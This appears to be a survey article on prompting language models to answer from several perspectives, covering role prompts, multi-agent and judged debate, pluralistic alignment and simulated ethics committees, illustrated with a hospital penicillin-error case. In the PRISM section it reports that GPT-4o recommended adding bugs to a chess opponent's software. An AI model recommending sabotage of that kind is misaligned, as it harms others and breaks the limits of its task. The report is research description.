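# Language models that answer from several perspectives: designs, tests, and the relation to deliberation and debate

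## What it means for a language model to answer from several perspectives

A large language model writes text by predicting, fragment by fragment, what is likely to come next. A user types a question, called the prompt, and usually gets one answer in one voice. Over the past few years, researchers have built methods that have the model work through several perspectives, either to reach a single answer or to show the reader the perspectives side by side. In this work, a perspective is a standpoint with its own values, knowledge and focus of attention, such as a ward nurse's or a utilitarian's.

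Suppose a hospital doctor prescribes penicillin to a child known to be allergic to it, and the pharmacist catches the mistake before anyone gives the drug. Should the hospital tell the parents?

The General Medical Council's *Openness and honesty when things go wrong* leaves British doctors to use their professional judgement about whether to tell a family about such near misses, and gives reasons on both sides. The family may lose trust if they are not told, but hearing about a mistake that did no harm may distress or confuse them unnecessarily.

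One design splits the question among three roles. In the normative role, the model writes what ought to be done. Here it would probably write that the hospital should tell the parents about the mistake, because they decide on the child's behalf, and a hospital that chooses which of its mistakes they hear about is deciding for them. Chamberlain, Koniaris and Wu (2012) made a similar argument for telling patients more in *Disclosure of "nonharmful" medical errors and other events*.

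The contextual role considers the particulars of the situation, such as whether these parents are already frightened, or whether the child will go to another hospital next month, where the same mistake could happen again. Clinicians often reason this way. *The views and experiences of patients and health‐care professionals* (Sattar, Johnson and Lawton, 2020) reviews a study in which one American physician said, "My job is to relieve anxiety, not to create it." Practice is similar, at least in Italy, where only 21% of the respondents to a survey, *Medical error in neonatal units*, always tell families about treatment errors.

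In the analytical role, the model checks the facts and the reasoning. It checks whether the error could still cause harm, because the General Medical Council requires doctors to tell the patient if it could. It also checks whether families want to know. *Which medical error to disclose to patients and by whom?* (Hammami, Attalah and Al Qadire, 2010) reports that 88% to 92% of patients in the few earlier studies wanted to hear about near misses, but only 35.5% of the 902 people in its own survey, at a hospital in Saudi Arabia, did. Because the results differ this much, an argument that relies on what families want should specify which families.

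In the synthesis step, the model may merge the three texts into one recommendation, to tell the parents briefly and in person once the ward has confirmed that no dose was given and has corrected the order. Or it may present the texts side by side and leave the decision to the reader. A merged answer is easier to act on, but it hides the fact that the normative role's text recommended telling the parents whatever the ward found. All three texts also come from one model with one training history, so they are not independent in the way that three doctors' opinions might be.

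### The parts these methods use

A role prompt is the instruction that sets up a role. *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (2026) uses objective, subjective and conceptual prompts, which closely resemble the three roles above. For a graduate-level science question, the subjective prompt instructs the model to identify likely traps and tempting wrong answers, and the conceptual prompt instructs it to identify the governing law or mechanism. Both tell the model not to pick an answer yet.

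Models choose each fragment partly by chance, so ten runs of the same prompt give ten somewhat different answers. A program can collect these samples and return the most frequent one. This is a majority vote, also called self-consistency when all the samples come from one model. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) tried up to 40 samples per question and found that more samples gave better accuracy. Voting involves no roles or discussion, so it is the obvious baseline for more complex methods. However, it needs answers that a program can match. Ten essays on the penicillin error can't be put to a vote until someone reduces each to "tell" or "don't tell", which removes the reasons.

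Many current models write a reasoning trace, intermediate text that comes before the final answer. Developers can also change the model itself through fine-tuning, which continues its training on chosen example texts, or through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer is often a model judge, a language model that grades or labels another model's output.

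### Four places to put the perspectives

The arrangement that needs the least computation puts every role into one output. In *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023) had the model list the characters a task calls for, write a contribution from each, and then, as the leading character, draft an answer, collect criticism from the rest and revise. For a story that had to mention the last song on Jay Chou's second album, GPT-4 included a Jay Chou fan among the characters, who supplied the song's title. When a story had to include the answers to ten trivia questions, the method included 84.7% of them, compared with 77.0% for a plain prompt. The weaker models they tried, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, showed no such benefit.

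Other designs run several instances of a model and pass messages between them. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), each copy first answers alone. The program then pastes the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt, asks for an updated answer, and repeats. In one example, the copies count the gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered 225 and another gave the correct answer, 595. With both answers in its prompt, the first copy changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595.

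Messages can also go in only one direction. In *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025) have a model invent six characters for each health scenario, such as a "Public Health Steward" with a utilitarian outlook. Each character comments on the scenario without seeing what the others wrote, and a main model then uses all six comments.

Perspectives may also appear in models that nobody designed to produce them. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, had a model judge label reasoning traces on 8,262 problems. Two models with reasoning training, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produced far more self-questioning, shifts of viewpoint and reconciliation than their counterparts without it. One trace on a chemistry problem contains the line "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." This could count as a second perspective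 or as a correction within a single line of thought, depending largely on how the judge's labels define a perspective.

The remaining arrangement trains a model to present several views. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) first fine-tuned small models to write a list of perspectives followed by a summary. They then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding lists for matching more of the viewpoints in a reference set and for having entries that differed from one another. The resulting models give several views without being prompted to.

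### Three aims, three tests

People want these methods for at least three reasons: to get more accurate answers, to represent reasonable views more fully, and to reason better about contested values. A method's success at one of these goals is weak evidence that it will succeed at another.

Accuracy is the easy one to test. The chest holds 595 gems, and a program can compare the model's answer with the key.

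The penicillin question has no answer key, so to test representation, someone has to draw up a reference set of viewpoints and measure coverage, the share of them that an answer represents. Methods that improve accuracy can reduce coverage. The copies in the procedure of Du and colleagues almost always converged on a single answer, which is a drawback when a question has no single correct answer. Adding roles doesn't guarantee more coverage either. With the invented characters of Zhong and colleagues, coverage on health scenarios rose from 32.4% to 44.3% for Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 38.6% to 30.2% for Gemma-7B.

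Reasoning about values needs a different test, because an answer can list every reasonable view without weighing any of them. *MoReBench* (2025) scores the reasoning process rather than the verdict, since careful people reach different verdicts. Experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, each with a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a model judge checks which of them a reasoning trace meets. To test whether the criteria favoured one side, the researchers had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, with no significant difference. Results on existing mathematics, coding and science benchmarks did not predict how well models did on MoReBench, which is the best reason to keep the tests separate.

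A high score on such criteria may still mislead, because a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Haas and colleagues raised this concern in 2026, and *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes it up. One response is to challenge the model's arguments. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) uses 200 ambiguous dilemmas, asks the model critical questions about the argument it gave, and scores its defence.

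A low score may understate what a model can do. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) presents evidence that models, even some small ones, reason well about moral questions when the set-up is better at drawing the ability out. So when a role prompt raises a moral reasoning score, it is hard to tell whether the roles improved the reasoning or brought out what the model could already do.

### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

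*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out three forms of representation, and most later work uses its terms.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question *x*, the window *W(x)* is the set of all reasonable answers. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every answer in *W(x)*. On the penicillin question, it would give the case for always telling the parents, the case for telling them when they have some use for the information, and the case for saying nothing when nothing happened. This approach risks false balance if whoever defines the window includes unreasonable answers.

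A steerable model takes a question and an attribute, such as a value, a school of thought or a group, and gives an answer that faithfully reflects that attribute. For example, if a user asks for the view of a patients' advocate who puts honesty above comfort, the model gives only that view. If the attribute is a broad group, the model's likely error is to give a stereotype of that group.

Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as some reference population does. Respondents to the Saudi survey chose the mildest error they would want to hear about, and 35.5% chose near misses, 22.7% minor harm, 15.9% moderate harm and 21.4% major harm, while 4.5% did not want to hear about any errors. A model that matched them would pick the near-miss option in about 355 of 1,000 runs. If the reference population were the patients in the earlier studies, the model would pick it in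 around 900. Somebody has to choose the population, and the model will often give a common opinion even when it is harmful.

Matching the overall figure isn't enough either. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows this with an invented example, and the Saudi survey by Hammami and colleagues provides a real one. In that survey, 44% of women and 26% of men wanted to hear about near misses. A model that swapped these percentages would still give an overall figure of about 34.5%, one point off the actual figure.

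The synthesis step differs across the three forms, even when the roles stay the same. In Zhong and colleagues' system, the main model summarises all the characters' comments for an Overton answer and selects the most relevant character for a steerable one. For a distributional answer, the system combines the probabilities that the characters' responses give to each option.

Research is unevenly divided among the three kinds. Wu and Bodhwani sorted the work that names both an objective and a real human reference group, and made 38 placements: 18 distributional, 16 steerable and four Overton. Their criteria are strict, so the counts tell us little about the field's total output. Still, they found the least work on Overton pluralism, which is mostly what is being claimed for a method that shows its reader several views.

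### Deliberation, debate and the origins of the idea

In deliberation, participants with different views exchange and weigh reasons to reach a better-reasoned position rather than to win. In multi-agent debate, several model instances read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In judged debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a less capable or less informed judge decides between them.

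The literature uses "debate" and "deliberation" more loosely. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate. Only some definitions require a common final answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also applies the term to a system in which two models take opposite sides and a third acts as judge. Park, Maciejovsky and Puranam (2025), in *Thinking with Many Minds*, use "synthetic deliberation" for a discussion that a language model simulates between characters, in which nobody holds the views expressed.

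Judged debate arose separately, from the problem of supervising AI on tasks too complicated for a person to check directly. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI agents take turns making short statements and a human judges which agent gave the most true and useful information.

Papers on the cooperative designs usually trace them to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology* (1977), Minsky drew on a theory he was developing with Seymour Papert, in which the mind is an organised society of very simple, communicating "agents". In the *Prologue* to his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he sets out to explain how a mind can be put together from small components, "each mindless by itself." Du and colleagues named the book as their inspiration, and the "society of thought"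 of Kim and colleagues echoes its title.

Multi-agent debate is more loosely based on Minsky's theory than the names suggest. Minsky's agents can do only things that need no thought, while every participant in a multi-agent debate is a complete language model that could have answered alone. A theory of how intelligence arises from parts that lack it gives no particular reason to expect three language models to answer better than one.

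Early experimental results looked good. In 2023, three copies of a ChatGPT model that debated for two rounds solved 85% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. One copy alone solved 77% and a majority vote solved 81%, though the error margins for debate and the majority vote overlap. Many more studies followed. Motger and colleagues reviewed 14 from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, in a search that ended in July 2025. Most use much the same design, in which every copy sees every other copy's full answer and a vote decides the final one. The reviewers say that researchers adopted this design by convention, without systematically comparing it with the alternatives.

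## Prompting one model to take several roles

A designer who wants one model to answer from several perspectives must decide which roles to use, what to tell each one, which roles read one another's text, and what to do with the texts at the end.

The choice of roles limits which perspectives can appear in the answer. Designers can fix the roles in advance, have the model pick them for each question, or take them from sources such as ethical theories or survey respondents. A fixed set makes answers to different questions easier to compare, but it may lack a role that a particular question needs. A model that picks its own roles can adapt them to the question, but it will probably overlook the same perspectives it overlooks in its ordinary answers.

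Instructions that tell each role what to leave out help make the texts differ. If three roles each answer the whole question, the reader is likely to get three similar answers.

If the model writes each role's text without seeing the others, it can't copy from them, but it also can't correct their mistakes. If it writes the texts in turn and sees the earlier ones, the first text influences all the later ones, so the order of the roles affects the results. The program can then merge the texts, select one or show them all.

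### The three roles applied to the hospital error

Below are example instructions for the normative, contextual and analytical roles in the penicillin case. They are an illustration, not a published system. In this example, the user has also told the model that the child's mother has asked twice whether the ward knows about the allergy, and that the child will move to another hospital next month.

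| Role | Instruction | What the model might write |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | State what the hospital ought to do and which duty requires it. Give the strongest reason against. Assume nothing about the family beyond the facts supplied. | The hospital should tell the parents. They consent to treatment for the child, and they can't do that properly if the hospital filters what they learn about its mistakes. The strongest reason against is that the news may frighten them without helping the child. |
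| Contextual | Describe what is particular to this case. List any missing facts that could matter. Recommend nothing. | The mother has asked about the allergy twice, so silence would now mean evading a direct question. The child's records will go to another hospital. It is unclear whether those records list the allergy. |
| Analytical | Read the other two texts. Check each fact and each step of the reasoning. Add no recommendation. | Nobody has confirmed that the child had no earlier dose. The mother asked whether staff know about the allergy, not whether anything went wrong, so silence would not evade her question, but a bare "yes" would probably mislead her. The normative argument would also require the hospital to report every trivial slip. |

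The normative and contextual roles write separately because the contextual role might pick out details that support the recommendation if it had the recommendation in its prompt. The analytical role comes last and reads both texts, because otherwise it could check only the user's description. Here it corrects the contextual text, which treated a question about the allergy as a question about mistakes.

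The instruction for the synthesis step might be to write one recommendation of at most 60 words and keep any objection that changes what the hospital should do. The model might then write: "Check the drug chart to confirm that the child has had no penicillin. Then tell both parents today, in person. The mother has asked twice about the allergy, and a simple assurance would mislead her. Before the transfer, make sure the records list the allergy."

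This is a usable answer for the ward. It leaves out the objection about trivial slips because that objection doesn't affect this case. A hospital writing a general disclosure policy would need that objection more than anything else in the three texts, so it would do better to see all three.

Such an answer might be just as good without the roles. A single prompt could tell the model to state the duties, list the particulars and check the reasoning without assigning any roles. Testing whether the roles help would require comparing the two prompts at similar length, a comparison that published tests of role prompting rarely include.

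### Characters, or just a list of options

In Solo Performance Prompting, a 2023 method, GPT-4 invents the characters that a task calls for. The prompt contains a general instruction and two worked examples. In one, an assistant and a mathematics expert solve an arithmetic game. In the other, a larger group, including a ten-year-old child who represents the audience, writes a poem.

Wang, Mao and colleagues compared the method with a plain prompt, chain-of-thought prompting and Self-Refine. Chain-of-thought prompting tells the model to write out a plan or steps before it answers. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own answer and rewrites it. The tasks were the trivia stories, a word game called Codenames and a set of logic puzzles. In Codenames, GPT-4 writes a one-word hint for a group of target words and then, in a separate run, guesses the targets from the hint.

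| Task (GPT-4, score in %) | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | Self-Refine | Solo Performance Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story with five trivia answers | 74.6 | 67.1 | 73.9 | 79.9 |
| Codenames | 75.4 | 72.7 | 64.6 | 79.0 |
| Logic puzzles | 57.7 | 65.8 | 60.0 | 68.3 |

On the 200 logic puzzles, most of the gain comes from writing out the steps. Chain-of-thought prompting scores 8.1 points higher than the plain prompt, and the characters add another 2.5. On the story task, chain-of-thought prompting made the results worse. The plans it produced were sensible, but the stories still contained factual errors. The characters wrote down facts before the story began, which may be all they contributed. None of the baselines told GPT-4 to answer the trivia questions first and then write the story.

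When Wang, Mao and colleagues had GPT-4 write a detailed profile for each character, the scores did not improve, so a name such as "Film Expert" seems to be enough. When they fixed the characters as an "AI Assistant" and an "Expert", the scores fell on all three tasks. This suggests that specific roles help, but some of the drop probably came from the fixed version's tendency to stop before giving an answer, as if waiting for the user. The researchers consider it unclear how much a persona improves a model's knowledge of a subject.

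In *DiPT*, Just, Dabas and colleagues (2024) prompt a model to consider several answers or methods instead of using characters. For a multiple-choice question, the model explains whether each option could be right. For an open question, it lists several methods and solves the problem with each. They added this step to chain-of-thought prompting and tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 questions per task. Accuracy rose from 87% to 93% at sorting questions by type, from 85% to 89% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and from 88% to 90% on mathematics problems. These gains are about as large as those from invented characters, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

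One of their examples also shows how a synthesis step can go wrong. The problem is to add the integers from −27 to 26, which sum to −27. The model answered 0 when given a plain prompt or a chain-of-thought prompt. When told to use several methods, it got −27.5 from the formula for an arithmetic series and −27 from two other methods. It then gave the correct answer, −27, but incorrectly said that all three methods agreed. A reader who saw only the model's final paragraph would not know that one method had failed.

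### Who reads whose text

Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues (2025), in *Plurals*, treat the flow of text between roles as a setting that the user controls. Plurals is a software library, first released in 2024, for building groups of simulated participants. Each participant has a profile, a task and "combination instructions", which tell it how to use what the others wrote. The user then picks a structure:

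- In an ensemble, the participants write in parallel and see nothing of one another's work.
- In a chain, each participant builds on earlier responses. The user can limit how many of these it sees and can shuffle the order between rounds.
- In a debate, two participants respond to each other in turn.
- In a graph, the user draws the links one by one, so some participants can have more influence than others.

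One of their sample programs reviews an email about a workplace incident. A simulated woman responds first, and a human resources manager, a public relations officer and a new employee receive her response before writing theirs. The hospital design above can also be described as a graph, with links from the normative and contextual roles to the analytical one. A moderator that takes no part in the discussion can summarise the result, and it can also write its own instructions for the summary.

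Three experiments tested whether simulated focus groups produce text that real people prefer. In one, GPT-4o wrote descriptions of a solar panel company meant to appeal to American conservatives. The baseline descriptions came from a plain prompt. In the Plurals version, ten simulated conservatives, with profiles based on real survey respondents, said what they would want from such a company, and a moderator then wrote the description. Twenty conservatives each compared 15 pairs of descriptions and chose the Plurals version 88% of the time. In earlier trials, the plain prompt had tended to produce political clichés, such as a company founded by a veteran. The simulated conservatives mostly asked for practical things.

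The other two experiments used Claude Sonnet and a stronger baseline, a chain-of-thought prompt. Three simulated liberals criticised a first draft, and another model call revised it. Liberal parents preferred the revised description of a charter school in 69% of trials, and liberals preferred the revised proposal for a homeless shelter in their neighbourhood in 66%.

These results measure only appeal. A description that liberal parents prefer isn't necessarily more accurate or better reasoned, and it doesn't necessarily cover more views. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a system that can tailor its writing to an audience in this way can also be used to manipulate that audience.

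More structure can also help participants use each other's knowledge. *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026) has the roles exchange messages of defined types, record unresolved tensions and end with an explicit result. On 45 tasks in seven domains, this method beat unstructured debate on non-routine problems and did especially well when each participant had only part of the relevant information. It also cost much more to run than simpler methods. The hospital design is unlikely to get the same benefit, because all three of its roles start from the same facts.

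*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that discussion improves the collective judgement of language models provided that the models come from different families. A single model playing every role can't meet this condition.

Park and colleagues simulate discussion for a different reason, which is to help the person who reads it. People can imagine how others would argue, but they struggle to keep several viewpoints distinct at once. In synthetic deliberation, the model keeps track of the viewpoints and explores them in parallel, while the user controls how to combine them. Park and colleagues demonstrate the method with a custom GPT-based model and suggest it for strategic planning, policymaking and conflict resolution. Testing whether it improves decisions would require experiments with people rather than benchmarks.

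### Selecting one perspective

A model can also consider several perspectives and then use only one. In *Perspective Transition of Large Language Models for Solving Subjective Tasks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let the model answer directly, answer in a role such as an expert, or write a discussion between characters and answer as an onlooker. They use a single prompt to ask the model to rate its confidence that each perspective would give the right answer, and then to use the one it rates highest.

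In one example, the model had to decide whether "Adam did not understand the root of the crisis" paraphrases a sentence in which Adam did not understand the crisis's solution. The model gave the onlooker's perspective 85%, the role 70% and the direct answer 60%. It then wrote a short conversation in which one character pointed out that the cause of a problem is not its solution, and the model correctly answered "false".

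The researchers tested the method on 12 tasks, including sarcasm, dark humour, political stance and social norms. They call these tasks subjective, but each question has one labelled answer, so the scores measure accuracy. GPT-4 averaged 71.8 with a plain prompt, 73.0 with a role prompt alone, 78.2 with a method that always writes a discussion first, and 80.8 with the new method. Most of GPT-4's improvement therefore came from the simulated discussion, and the freedom to choose a perspective added the last 2.6 points. The choice mattered more with GPT-3.5, which scored 62.2, 64.2, 68.9 and 77.9 in the same order.

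Removing any one perspective lowered the results by 1.3 to 2.5 points on average, and removing the onlooker did the most damage.

The method is a poor fit for questions like the penicillin one, because the reader would see only the view the model was most confident in. Confidence is a reasonable way to choose between routes to a correct answer, but a much worse way to choose between a duty to be honest and a duty not to frighten people.

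### Integrating all of them

The December 2026 method in *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* merges its objective, subjective and conceptual perspectives instead of choosing one. One pass works as follows:

1. For each pair of perspectives, the model writes a short statement of where the two diverge on the input.
2. The model writes all three perspectives three times over. Each time, a different perspective takes the lead, and the prompt includes the two statements that concern it.
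3. The program keeps only the three leading texts, and the model merges them with the input into a summary.
4. The model answers the question from the summary.

In an optional second layer, GPT-4o mini judges whether the summary fits the three texts, whether the input supports it, and whether it adds anything. If all three verdicts are positive, the process stops, unless this is the first cycle. If two are positive, the program looks for questions that the summary leaves open and has the model answer the input again from there. If only one is positive, the program adds the reasons for the two negative verdicts to the next prompt. If none are positive, it starts again from the original input and divides it more finely. The main experiments allowed up to four cycles.

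In one run, the input was a story in which a character puts a stuffed rabbit in a cardboard box and later moves it to a storage bin. The first summary left out the box. The judge that compares the summary with the input flagged the omission, and the program ran another cycle.

The researchers tested five small models on science questions, stories about false beliefs, logic tasks and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. With four cycles, the method beat direct answering in 19 of 27 combinations of model and task. The largest gains by far came on puzzles in which people swap objects and the model must say who ends up with what. With seven objects, GPT-4.1 nano scored 17.6% when it answered directly, close to chance, and 85.6% after a single pass. On graduate-level science questions, its score rose only from 42.9% to 46.5% after a single pass and to 47.0% after four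 cycles.

The results on the swapping puzzles have a simple explanation. A model that answers directly has to work out seven swaps at once, while the summary lists who holds what before the model answers. Any method that got the model to write this down might do as well, and an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt is the obvious one to try. The researchers compared their method only with direct answering, and they name the chain-of-thought comparison as their next experiment.

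The same tendency to retell events caused the worst failures. Some questions about the stories concern nested beliefs, such as where one character thinks another believes an object is. The correct answer is usually the object's original location, because the characters left the room before anyone moved it, but the summaries often reported only the move. GPT-4.1 nano scored 53.0% on these questions when answering directly and 42.9% after one pass. A model that answers from a summary of the roles' output cannot use facts the summary omits.

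The paper also tests whether the three perspectives differ, which few others do. On all four tasks examined, texts from different perspectives had fewer input words in common than texts from the same perspective with a different surrounding prompt, so the role prompts did change what the model picked out. However, the method did not help more on inputs where the perspectives differed more. Across three tasks, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.12, and none was significant. The test is not strong. On the swapping puzzles, for instance, 179 of 250 items went from wrong to right, which leaves little variation to explain. Still, it gives no support to the idea that the difference between perspectives produces the gains.

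### The cost of the extra text

Role methods usually have the model write far more than the baseline does, and extra text can improve answers regardless of its content. One pass of the polycontextural method makes 13 calls before the one that answers the question, while direct answering makes one call in total. The four-cycle version makes several passes, and for most of the models tested, a different and sometimes larger model writes the feedback. In the solar panel experiment, the focus group took 11 calls and the method it was compared with took one. The charter school and homeless shelter versions took five. A fairer baseline for these experiments would be a model that criticises and revises its own draft over the same number of calls, without simulating liberals.

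The two methods that fit into a single output are less exposed to this objection. Self-Refine scored lower than Solo Performance Prompting on every task, despite needing three times as many calls. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured the length of GPT-4's responses and found that their method outperformed most of its rivals while producing less text. Extra calls or longer text can't explain these results, though neither result isolates the effect of the roles. Comparisons at equal computation are more informative, and most of them concern discussion between several copies of a model.

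### Do expert roles add expertise?

"Answer as an experienced lawyer" is perhaps the most common role prompt. It could help by bringing out legal knowledge the model would otherwise not use, or by changing how the model approaches the question. In *Towards Multi-Agent Reasoning Systems for Collaborative Expertise Delegation*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had one small reasoning model play all the experts in groups of three, and tested the groups on four subjects from MMLU-Pro. The experts answered in sequence, each reading the full response of the one before it and only the final answers of those further back.

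| Questions (accuracy in %) | Mathematics experts | Finance experts | Medical experts | Legal experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78.0 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 76.4 |
| Business | 65.4 | 64.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| Health | 28.9 | 26.8 | 30.4 | 26.1 |
| Law | 18.3 | 19.2 | 18.5 | 20.8 |

The matching experts came first in three of the four subjects. Xu and colleagues conclude that simulated expertise helps with contextual reasoning, where a model applies knowledge to a particular situation, and has little effect on factual recall or mathematics. They count health and law as contextual.

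The figures support this only weakly. The matching experts beat the next-best group by 1.6 percentage points in both law and mathematics. The relative gain was larger in law (8.3%, against 2.1% in mathematics) because the model scored much lower in law to begin with. On the 1,101 law questions in the full benchmark, 1.6 points would be about 18 questions. The results also count business as mathematical reasoning, which leaves no subject to represent factual recall, so no figure supports that part of the conclusion.

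A more basic problem is that every group in the table has a role. The experiment compares the right expert with the wrong one, so it can't show whether a lawyer prompt improves answers about law or a doctor prompt makes them worse.

The polycontextural method produced almost the reverse pattern on the same benchmark. With four cycles, GPT-4o mini rose from 27.0% to 42.7% in mathematics and fell from 34.5% to 28.0% in law. The likely reason is that GPT-4o mini was answering directly, so the extra calls gave it room to work through the problems. The model that Xu and colleagues used already does this in mathematics, because it writes a long reasoning trace before every answer. Which subjects benefit from roles therefore depends heavily on how the model answers without them.

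Xu and colleagues also compared specialists in different parts of a field with a solver, a critic and a coordinator. The specialists did about 1.25% better in relative terms, averaged over the expert groups, and their responses were less alike. This is weak evidence against the hospital design, whose analytical role is much like a critic, because the difference is small and comes from multiple-choice questions, where a critic has no argument about duties to examine.

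### When a model drops its role

All these designs assume that the model follows its role prompt. This assumption did not always hold in *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of how many different answers Malaysians find acceptable on contested local questions. The researchers used three current models to write three responses to each prompt, one agreeing, one disagreeing and one taking a balanced position, on matters such as religion, language policy and showing solidarity with Gaza at work. The models did not always keep to the assigned positions, and on sensitive prompts the responses sometimes converged on safe or hedged ones. The researchers therefore analysed the responses as three candidate answers rather than three distinct stances.

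They mention this problem as a limitation but don't report how often it happened. It matters because it arose on the kind of question for which people most want several perspectives.

Other evidence suggests that models follow some instructions quite well. Ashkinaze and colleagues generated two-round debates on American ballot measures. One line in the prompt favoured either rational arguments or emotional ones, such as stories and testimony. Crowd workers who saw both versions correctly identified which was which 89% of the time. In another test, GPT-4o had to refuse requests that risked one kind of harm, either environmental or physical, and accept all others. It decided correctly in 91% of 360 trials, although the trials repeated only six different requests.

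Neither task required the model to defend a position it would normally soften, because writing with more emotion is a matter of style and the six requests were chosen to fall clearly on one side or the other. While developing Plurals, the researchers noticed that models kept to their political profiles better when the prompt told them not to be "overly polite". This fits the drift towards caution in the responses to the Malaysian prompts.

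In the hospital design, the normative role is probably the most vulnerable. The model might write that openness and reassurance both matter and that the staff should use their judgement, instead of stating that the hospital should tell the parents. The synthesis step would then combine three cautious texts into one cautious recommendation, which would look balanced even though no role had argued for either side. A designer can check for this by removing the labels from the role texts and asking someone to guess which role produced each. If they can't, the three texts all give the same perspective.

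## Systems that argue from several ethical standpoints

Researchers have designed several role-prompting systems for moral and policy questions. These questions have no answer key, so the systems are meant either to find a decision that respects several standpoints or to show where the standpoints conflict. In every design, someone has to choose the standpoints, and the system needs a way to finish when the standpoints still conflict.

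### A rule-setter and a challenger

*A Three-Branch Checks-and-Balances Framework* (Chang, 2024) describes an early design modeled on the separation of powers. An ordinary language model writes the text, and a component called DIKE enforces ethical rules. A third component, ERIS, challenges DIKE's decisions from the standpoint of other cultures and contexts, partly to prevent excessive censorship.

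Chang (2025), a longer version of the paper, describes the procedure. DIKE places a text on a scale of emotional tone, such as seven steps from despair to joy, and proposes a revision if the tone falls outside the range an administrator allows. ERIS then argues against the proposal. The debate starts at a "contentiousness" of 90%, and the program divides that figure by 1.2 before each round of rebuttals, so it falls to about 10% after 12 rounds. If the debate doesn't end in agreement, human moderators decide.

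In Chang's example, someone complains in a post that immigrants are "flooding into our country" and "stealing jobs". In the revised version, immigration affects the job market "in complex ways, presenting both challenges and opportunities". Chang presents this as a change of tone, but it also replaces the writer's opinion with a milder one.

Chang tested the design on love letters because GPT-4 and Gemini refused to process hate speech. On 24 letters, DIKE's method was 11.3 percentage points more accurate at identifying tone than GPT-4 with a plain prompt. This result provides little evidence about ethics, and no experiment measured whether the challenger improved any decision.

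### Seven worldviews and a mediator

Diamond (2025), in *PRISM*, uses seven fixed worldviews: survival, emotional, social, rational, pluralistic, narrative-integrated (concerned with meaning over a lifetime) and nondual (which sees no boundary between self and world). A chain of prompts takes the model through five steps:

1. The model answers the question from each worldview separately and states the assumptions behind each answer.
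2. It merges the seven answers into one.
3. It reviews the merged answer from each worldview and grades any conflicts by severity.
4. It proposes changes to resolve the most serious conflicts.
5. It writes a final answer that includes these changes.

Diamond compared PRISM with GPT-4o on a few examples. To raise test scores in a school district, GPT-4o suggested cutting arts and sports, while PRISM suggested combining them with the core subjects. In a chess game where the system could alter the opponent's software, GPT-4o recommended adding bugs, while PRISM recommended playing well. However, GPT-4o answered only once, so PRISM's extra text alone may explain the difference.

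Diamond wants the merged answer to be Pareto-optimal, which means that no worldview's concerns could be served better without serving another's worse. In the penicillin case, this rules out only wasteful options, such as an alarming letter where a calm conversation would inform the parents just as well. Telling the parents everything and telling them nothing are both Pareto-optimal, because the first is best for honesty and the second is best for avoiding distress. Diamond acknowledges that choosing between Pareto-optimal answers takes further value judgements, but also claims that the condition guarantees no tradition's core demands are neglected, which doesn't follow. PRISM also doesn't calculate whether an answer is Pareto-optimal. It uses a prompt that tells the model to balance the answers, and leaves what counts as balanced to the model.

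### A simulated ethics committee

Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, built a simulated committee called ADEPT and gave it a decision based on English guidance for health crises. A fictional regional health system expects 58 adults to need ventilators within 72 hours, and it has 32. The committee must recommend one of four rules:

- Reassessment: the patients most likely to survive get the ventilators. The hospital reassesses them every 48 hours and can move a ventilator from a patient whose score has worsened too far.
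- Tie-break lottery: the hospital ranks patients by the same score. If patients tie for the last ventilator, it draws lots, with an extra ticket for people from the most deprived areas and for front-line health staff.
- No withdrawal: the hospital allocates once, by initial score, and continues treatment unless the patient dies or treatment becomes futile.
- Worker bonus: this works like reassessment, but essential workers get an extra point.

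OpenAI's o3 model plays every member. Each member has a file that lists its guiding principle, the questions it asks, its criteria for deciding and the moves it must avoid. The members make opening statements, reply to one another and vote by secret ballot.

Zohny ran two panels of six. Four characters sat on both, and two seats changed hands.

| Character | Vote on first panel | Vote on second panel |
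|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Tie-break lottery | Tie-break lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassessment | Tie-break lottery |
| Consequentialist | Reassessment | Tie-break lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Tie-break lottery | No withdrawal |
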